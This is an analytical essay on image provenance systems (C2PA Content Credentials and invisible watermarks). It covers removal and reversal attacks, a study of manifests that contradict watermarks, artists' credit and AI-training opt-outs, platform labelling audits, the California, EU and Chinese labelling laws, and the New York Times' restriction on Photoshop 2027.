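Collomosse and Parsons accept that attackers can strip or copy the watermark. They argue that secrecy would not help much, because any browser must be able to read the watermark, and attackers can experiment with a public reader. Young and colleagues also see this danger, but recommend that a company use multiple watermarks or unique keys before it opens its reader to the public. They still expect sophisticated attackers to defeat all three techniques.

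Google adds both C2PA metadata and its proprietary watermark, SynthID, to images from Gemini, and IPTC reports that OpenAI has announced it will adopt SynthID too. Secret watermarks are harder to attack but also harder to use together. C2PA's rules require a validator to query every registered watermarking system, because there is no way to tell in advance which one a picture contains. Adobe and the watermarking company Digimarc have tried to make this easier. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials* describes their demonstration of a single browser extension that reads both companies' watermarks.

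Durable credentials should therefore work quite well against careless websites and casual copying, but they offer much less protection against someone trying to remove the record.

### Reversal attacks

Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" for attacks that make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. An attacker can discredit a genuine photograph by making a trivial change to it with an AI tool. The tool truthfully records that it used AI, and a website that shows only an "AI" label makes the whole picture look fake. The New York Times feared that Photoshop would accidentally discredit its photographers in a similar way.

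Young and colleagues would counter this attack by showing the original picture and marking the edited area, so that viewers could see how little had changed. They also suggest that photographers could one day keep their manifests in a shared system, so that investigators could recover the earlier record if someone else re-signed a photograph as synthetic.

The opposite attack uses a stolen certificate to sign a credential that describes a synthetic image as a camera photograph. The Nikon forgery shows that the danger is real. A validator can reject the credential if the theft is known and the list of trusted signers is up to date. Otherwise, even a tool that shows only high-confidence results may display the false record.

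### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

A watermark could also expose a false manifest, but only if someone compares the two. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a valid manifest describes a picture as human-edited while a watermark identifies it as AI-generated. The two can conflict because C2PA does not require a signer to disclose that a picture came from AI.

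The researchers made 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available generator, and prepared four versions of each. The first had neither a watermark nor a manifest. The second had Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta. The third had the watermark and a manifest that disclosed the use of AI, and the fourth had the watermark and a misleading manifest that mentioned only editing. They then made three altered copies of the fourth version by compressing it, cropping it and simulating a screenshot. This gave 3,500 test images, including 2,000 in which the manifest contradicted the watermark.

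They also submitted one of the images to the public Content Credentials Verify tool. The tool reported that the picture was AI-generated when it carried the honest manifest, and human-edited when it carried the misleading one. It warned that it did not recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made their own certificate, but it did not check the watermark.

The proposed check reads both signals and flags any disagreement. It classified all 3,500 images correctly, including the 2,000 whose signals contradicted each other. The Pixel Seal watermark holds 256 bits, and the software counted it as present if more than 75% of the bits were correct. Among the compressed, cropped and screenshot versions, the worst image had about 90% of its bits correct. Images without a watermark averaged 50%, as expected by chance.

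The perfect score mainly reflects how well one strong watermark survived mild processing, because comparing the watermark with the manifest is easy once the software has read it correctly. Nobody tried to remove the watermark in this test. The researchers also included no genuine signed photographs, so the result does not show how often the check would wrongly flag a photographer's work. If a weaker watermark failed, the misleading manifest would be the only evidence left.

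A contradiction also does not prove that anyone lied, because an editor may not know that someone else's picture was AI-generated. Nemecek and colleagues suggest that C2PA could require editing software to check for watermarks before it signs. This seems sensible because it would catch honest mistakes early. But the software would need access to many companies' watermark readers, and some of those companies keep their methods secret.

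### Signing a work to claim credit

Durable credentials also support Parsons's pitch to artists about credit. PetaPixel's *Adobe Pushes Content Authenticity Forward With a Free Web App* (2024) quotes Parsons on photographers whose work people repost without permission, and on illustrators whose style AI companies have used for training. Adobe designed its Content Authenticity app partly for these artists.

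Adobe's free Content Authenticity app entered public beta in April 2025. ETCentric's *Adobe Launches Its Content Authenticity App in Public Beta* (2025) reports that users can sign as many as 50 images at once and add links to their websites and social media accounts. They can also confirm their names through LinkedIn's verification service. The app adds signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and it accepts work made without Adobe's software. Parsons compares the process to "an artist signing their work" in Creative Bloq's *The new Content Authenticity web app launches at Adobe MAX London*.

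This helps an illustrator whose drawing spreads without a caption, because a stranger with the right software could recover the illustrator's name from a copy and perhaps offer a commission. The benefit does not depend on the public learning to doubt unsigned pictures, and most of the people involved have no reason to attack the watermark. But readers do have to look for the credentials. When the app launched, many platforms did not display them, and people had to install a browser extension to see them.

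A verified name shows who signed a picture, but not that the same person made it. Parsons told Watson that people can also add credentials to older work. This is useful for an artist with a large archive, but Young and colleagues warn that people can add false information when they sign an existing file. Someone who signs a stolen drawing under a verified name at least leaves evidence of who signed it. In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) treat origin, authorship and permission as separate claims that need separate evidence.

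Collomosse and Parsons also want to pay artists whose work contributes to an AI image. In one experiment, Adobe's researchers put a different watermark on each group of similar training images, and the trained model reproduced those watermarks in its output. The researchers could trace generated images to as many as 4,096 groups in a model trained on one million images. But each group needed about a hundred images, so the method could not credit an individual photograph.

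### The request not to train

The app also lets creators request that generative AI models not train on or use their work. As of September 2025, according to Adobe's help page *Content Credentials generative AI training and usage preference*, only Spawning, a company that collects opt-outs, and Adobe's own Firefly supported this preference.

Firefly's support for the preference has limited effect on training, because Adobe says it trains Firefly only on licensed and public-domain material and so should not have been using an illustrator's private portfolio anyway. The preference does more to stop other people from using the work, since Firefly refuses a marked drawing if someone uploads it as a style reference. The drawback for creators is that Adobe Stock will not accept marked work.

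The developers that artists worry about most are outside this arrangement. Dezeen's *Adobe Content Authenticity app is designed to empower creators*, an article Adobe paid for, acknowledges that there is no guarantee other developers will heed the preference. In IT Brew's *Adobe's Content Authenticity app offers nutritional label to hungry LLMs* (2024), Parsons said that Adobe was talking to other AI providers about respecting it. In 2025 he told Creative Bloq that Adobe thinks they will "over time".

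There is little reason to expect developers to honor artists' requests not to train on their work unless a law or contract requires it. A developer that complies gives up training data that its competitors can still use, and artists can rarely tell who has ignored them. Even a willing developer may miss the request if a website has stripped the metadata and the developer's data-collection software does not check for watermarks. The request also cannot remove a work from a model already trained on it.

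European law could give the signal some legal force. Its copyright exception for text and data mining does not apply where rightsholders have expressly reserved their rights in an appropriate way, such as through a machine-readable notice on online content. The European Parliament (2026) notes that providers of general-purpose AI models then need authorisation.

Developers also need to know which opt-out notices they must respect. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes a fragmented set of opt-out standards, including C2PA, with different vocabularies. The European Commission has consulted on a list of protocols that AI providers must respect. The candidates include a training preference written for use with C2PA, and in July 2026 IPTC expected the final list late in the year. Including the preference on that list would help artists more than another voluntary promise, though regulators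 would still have to find and penalise developers that broke the rules.

### Privacy and the cost of staying anonymous

Crediting creators requires naming them, which can put them in danger. WITNESS, Sam Gregory's human-rights group, and the World Privacy Forum, a US research group, have warned that provenance records could expose journalists or their sources. A location and an exact time may be enough to identify whoever filmed a police beating.

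Parsons replies that credentials are opt-in and that creators choose what to disclose. The design partly supports this, because the core C2PA record describes tools and edits, while a person's or publisher's identity goes in a separate, optional statement. But the choice is harder to exercise in practice, because IPTC reports that many tools do not yet properly support redaction, the removal of sensitive details from a record. Until they do, IPTC advises newsrooms to delete all the C2PA metadata they receive and sign a new record containing only what they are willing to publish.

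This protects the source, who can confirm their identity privately to the newsroom, but readers can no longer trace the record back to the camera and have to trust the newsroom instead. IPTC quotes Paul Reinitz, a consultant formerly at Getty Images, as saying, "You can't have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity."

Durable credentials make the conflict worse. A photographer who regrets disclosing something can delete the metadata, but the watermark may still lead a stranger to the stored copy. The Content Authenticity Initiative accepts that some photojournalists will not want to store anything online, but they then cannot recover lost credentials. Adobe's training preference has a similar drawback, since an artist who wants to keep work out of AI training must first attach a public identity to it, either a verified name or a linked social media account.

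The defence that credentials are opt-in will also weaken if credentials succeed. IPTC hopes that a missing record alone will one day suggest that content may be untrustworthy, and Parsons told the Senate much the same. A witness who leaves out a credential for safety would then be easier to dismiss. Young and colleagues say that people may need other evidence to judge footage of human-rights abuses recorded without provenance tools.

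## Adoption, display on platforms and the law

Viewers can infer little from a missing credential until most media from honest sources has one, so Parsons's argument depends heavily on adoption. Adoption can mean that an organisation joins the CAI, a company builds a product that writes credentials, a platform reads the credentials in uploaded files, or a platform shows its users a label. Parsons mostly cites members and products when he reports progress. Journalists who tested what users see found much less progress.

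### Members

The Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) grew from more than 2,000 members in November 2023 to more than 6,000 at the start of 2026. It gained its 4,000th member in late 2024 and its 5,000th eight months later, according to its *5,000 members* (2025).

Members can leave or do very little. Weatherbed notes in *Sora is showing us how broken deepfake detection is* that Twitter was a founding member but withdrew without explanation after Elon Musk bought it.

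C2PA has a separate membership, and its most influential members sit on a steering committee. On 28 July 2026, C2PA announced that TikTok had joined Google, Meta and OpenAI on the committee. A seat gives a company a say in the standard but doesn't ensure that the company's own products use it. Meta was on the committee when Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that Meta did not seem to be adding credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai generator.

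### Products that write credentials

Leica announced the first camera with Content Credentials in 2023. Samsung followed in February 2025 with the Galaxy S25 phones, which use credentials for pictures that people create or edit with generative AI. That July, Sony announced the PXW-Z300, the first camcorder to support the C2PA standard for video.

Parsons was most enthusiastic about Google's Pixel 10. He wrote in the Content Authenticity Initiative's review of the year that it had put provenance "into the hands of millions of people". The Pixel matters more to his argument than the Galaxy because it also signs ordinary photographs, but a few million phones are a small fraction of the billions in use.

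Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for other companies, added support for Content Credentials in February 2025. About 20% of the web uses its services, but Cloudflare preserves credentials only when the site owner or creator asks it to, so actual use may be far lower than 20%.

AI companies have moved faster. OpenAI began adding credentials to DALL·E 3 images in 2024, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). In May 2026 the company announced that it had met C2PA's conformance requirements, added Google's SynthID watermark to its images and previewed a public tool that looks for both signals. In July it extended the watermark and the tool to audio. If the tool finds neither signal, the result is inconclusive, since someone may have removed them. Google also now adds C2PA metadata more consistently, according to Indicator.

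Governments have begun to sign their own media too. On 6 October 2026, the UK government's communications service announced a trial of C2PA's Content Credentials on some of its digital content over the following weeks. Citizens and journalists can put a file into Adobe's Inspect tool to check whether it came from an official channel. Because the trial covers only some content, an unsigned government video may still be genuine.

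### What users saw

In October 2025, Indicator reported that it had posted AI-made images and videos 516 times across Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of the posts, about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own in-app generator but no others, and Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own AI tools. None of the companies that responded disputed the findings.

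The same month, The Washington Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) and confirmed that the file had a credential naming OpenAI. Its reporters then posted the clip to eight platforms with the default settings. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to click to open. The notice described the clip as "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

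All eight platforms had also removed the credential. This is worse for Parsons than the missing labels, because viewers could not open the record even if they wanted to. The test used only one clip, and Meta and Pinterest had promised to use credentials only for AI images, but TikTok and LinkedIn had promised to label AI video.

Parsons conceded part of the problem in a reply to Indicator, writing that display on platforms "is inconsistent" because many platforms read C2PA data for internal purposes without showing it to users. He added, "We expect adoption of display to increase in the coming months." He sounded more upbeat in comments to Weatherbed, citing "meaningful progress across the industry". Weatherbed, who had reported on the CAI for three years, took weeks to realise that every video from the Sora app had a credential.

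Parsons's forecast that display would increase was mostly right. In its second audit, in 2026, Indicator found that every platform except Instagram had improved since October. It posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI to the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the posts, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

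If the auditor had chosen a different mix of tools, all of these percentages could have changed, because a post's chance of getting a label varied with the generator, the device used for the upload and the platform. But the test was easy, because the material came from large companies that have promised to mark their output.

The audits counted only AI labels, which a platform can base on a credential, a watermark, a detector or the uploader's own declaration. None of the tests involved a genuine photograph signed by a camera, so they cannot show how often platforms display the records of honest photographers, the part of the system most important to Parsons's argument.

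Instagram has tested an optional "AI creator" badge, which Fstoppers' *Artificial Intelligence in Photography* describes. The badge states that an account posts content "generated or modified with AI". It applies to the whole account, so viewers can't use it to tell whether a particular picture was made or modified with AI.

Brendan Quinn, who runs IPTC, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow and lack only the will. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, saw the audit as proof that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". Google's spokesperson told the Post that adoption would take time. Technical difficulty is a fairly weak excuse for a company that fails to label its own generator's output.

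### What Parsons asked of Congress

Parsons did not expect voluntary adoption to be enough and, in the Senate statement, asked Congress to consider requiring political campaigns to attach provenance to their online communications. Under the proposal, anyone who used editing technology to deceive the public could be held liable.

The statement also called for a duty to preserve provenance metadata wherever a file goes, since a platform could otherwise strip a campaign's credentials. It proposed that the House and Senate sign their own digital content as an example, and that federal agencies publish guidance for state and local election officials.

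Adobe had also made the first two recommendations to the Federal Election Commission, in response to a petition for rules on AI in campaign advertising. The commission closed that petition in September 2024 without writing new rules. Parsons welcomed President Biden's executive order of October 2023 because it promoted provenance labels on federal content, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

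Adobe now cites laws from California and the European Union as reasons for labelling. These laws mainly require AI companies to mark what their tools produce, whereas Parsons's campaign proposal was for honest political communicators to prove where their media came from.

### What the laws require

California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers of generative AI to include machine-readable information about the use of AI in content their tools create or alter. The requirement was to take effect on 1 January 2026, but an amendment, AB 853, postponed it to 2 August 2026.

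AB 853 also requires large platforms to tell users when reliable provenance data is available and to let them inspect it. Platforms may not knowingly strip this data where keeping it is technically feasible. These rules cover data from cameras as well as from AI generators. They apply from 1 January 2027 under the act as signed in October 2025, although The Washington Post reported that year that they would apply "from next year". The ban on stripping data is close to the duty to preserve metadata that Parsons requested, but it is state law and covers only large platforms.

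Article 50 of the EU AI Act divides duties between the companies that provide AI systems and the people or organisations that use them. As fotografie.nl explains, providers must generally make AI output detectable by machine. They are exempt if the system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the material or its meaning. Anyone who uses AI to publish a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, although creators of clearly artistic or satirical work can do so less obtrusively. Article 50 does not require a platform to display a provider's mark on a post it only hosts.

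The European rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Generative AI systems already on the market had until 2 December to meet the marking duty (Januschewsky, *Photoshop 2027*, 2026).

Mainland China acted earlier and has gone further on platforms. According to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction*, Chinese rules have required AI services since September 2025 to write a label into the metadata, and platforms to check for it and show a notice. The rules also forbid anyone to maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide the label.

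| Law | Duty on AI providers | Duty on platforms |
|---|---|---|
| California AI Transparency Act | Mark AI content, from 2 August 2026 | Show provenance data and avoid stripping it, from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Mark AI content, from 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems | None for merely hosting a post |
| Chinese labelling measures | Label the metadata, from 1 September 2025 | Check for the label and show a notice, from 1 September 2025 |

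When Indicator published the second audit, it described the California and EU rules as approved or about to take effect, so the audit's figures probably do not show the rules' full effect. Repeating the audit in 2027 would be a better test of that effect, at least in California.

The law has already changed what AI companies do. OpenAI extended its provenance work to text in the EU in October 2026 and named the AI Act as the reason. Adobe made a much larger change during August 2026. Its *Generative AI content transparency* describes how the company introduced automatic C2PA metadata for images, video, audio and text across Creative Cloud, Document Cloud, Firefly and its marketing software.

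Parsons wrote at the start of the year that regulation had "undeniably accelerated" adoption but had not created the CAI's mission. He is right about the mission, but without the law Adobe would probably not have made this metadata compulsory across its apps.

### Two records in one program

Photoshop now keeps two kinds of C2PA record. According to Adobe's help page, the automatic record may include the names of the application and AI model, the date and time, and whether AI generated the whole work or modified it. The optional record, which Adobe calls Content Credentials, includes the editing history only after the user enables it in the settings.

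The automatic record is a little better than the bare "AI" label Parsons warned senators about, because it distinguishes a modified picture from a wholly generated one. But Adobe doesn't list the photographer's name or a description of what the AI changed among the record's contents. The part most like a bare "AI" label has become compulsory, while the fuller record Parsons promised is still optional.

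In 2024, Meta began tagging images on Facebook and Instagram as made by AI. It changed the tag to "AI Info" after photographers complained that it mislabelled work they had only edited in Photoshop. The new tag was less accusing but not much more informative. The Verge reported that clicking it opened the same explanation as before, which covered both wholly generated images and those edited with tools such as Generative Fill.

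### The Times and Photoshop 2027

Adobe released Photoshop 2027 on 10 November 2026. Its new features include Relight, which adds virtual lights to a picture, and an upgraded Remove tool that also erases an object's shadow and reflection. Two weeks later, a photographer posted an email from The New York Times warning freelancers not to use the new version. Gràffica's *¿Por qué The New York Times ha prohibido a sus fotógrafos* (2026) reports that Graham James, a spokesman for the paper, confirmed the rule to PetaPixel. The rule applies to version 28.0.0 and later.

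Januschewsky finds the Times's rule extremely ironic because the paper helped to launch the CAI. But the complaint in the email was mainly about hidden AI. Unless photographers can tell which tools use generative AI, they cannot know whether a picture still meets the paper's standards.

The Times has said that it does not "retouch or digitally manipulate" its photographs beyond minimal colour adjustments. Maggie Harrison Dupré, writing for Futurism, quotes an email in which the paper barred freelancers from submitting anything that generative AI had "generated, modified or enhanced". If a photographer used the Remove tool to erase a drinks can from a pavement, the label would correctly show that the photographer had broken the rules, and a picture editor might be glad of it. The label does harm when the photographer did not know that a tool was generative, or when readers take it to mean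 that the whole scene is fake.

Adobe has not made clear which tools trigger its automatic labels. According to its help page, traditional AI features do not, but The Verge, as quoted by Slashdot, warned that even older options such as automated selection "may now be considered part of the AI suite". Januschewsky could not find a complete list of the triggering tools on Adobe's site and was unsure whether Relight is one of them. Users on Adobe's forum report that the label stays in the file after they delete the AI-generated layer.

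The Times's rule may not prevent the labels either. Photographers can comply by staying on Photoshop 2026, which lacks the newest tools, but Adobe's August rollout was not limited to the 2027 version, so using Generative Fill in the older program can still add a label. Checking each exported file for C2PA metadata before sending it to the paper would be more reliable than avoiding one version.

Adobe had not answered The Verge's questions by 24 November, and Januschewsky reports that it had answered no press inquiries by the 26th. A moderator on Adobe's forum came closest to giving an explanation. When a user complained that Lightroom, Adobe's other photo editor, kept an AI label on exported pictures even with Content Credentials switched off, the moderator replied that this was intentional and suggested the non-generative Heal tool for small repairs.

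Adobe's help page says that platforms decide how to display the metadata, and that users should contact them about unexpected labels. That advice is fair when a platform turns "modified" into "made by AI", but platforms cannot tell a photographer which Photoshop tools will add the metadata. Adobe could fix that by publishing a full list of those tools and warning users before a tool adds it.
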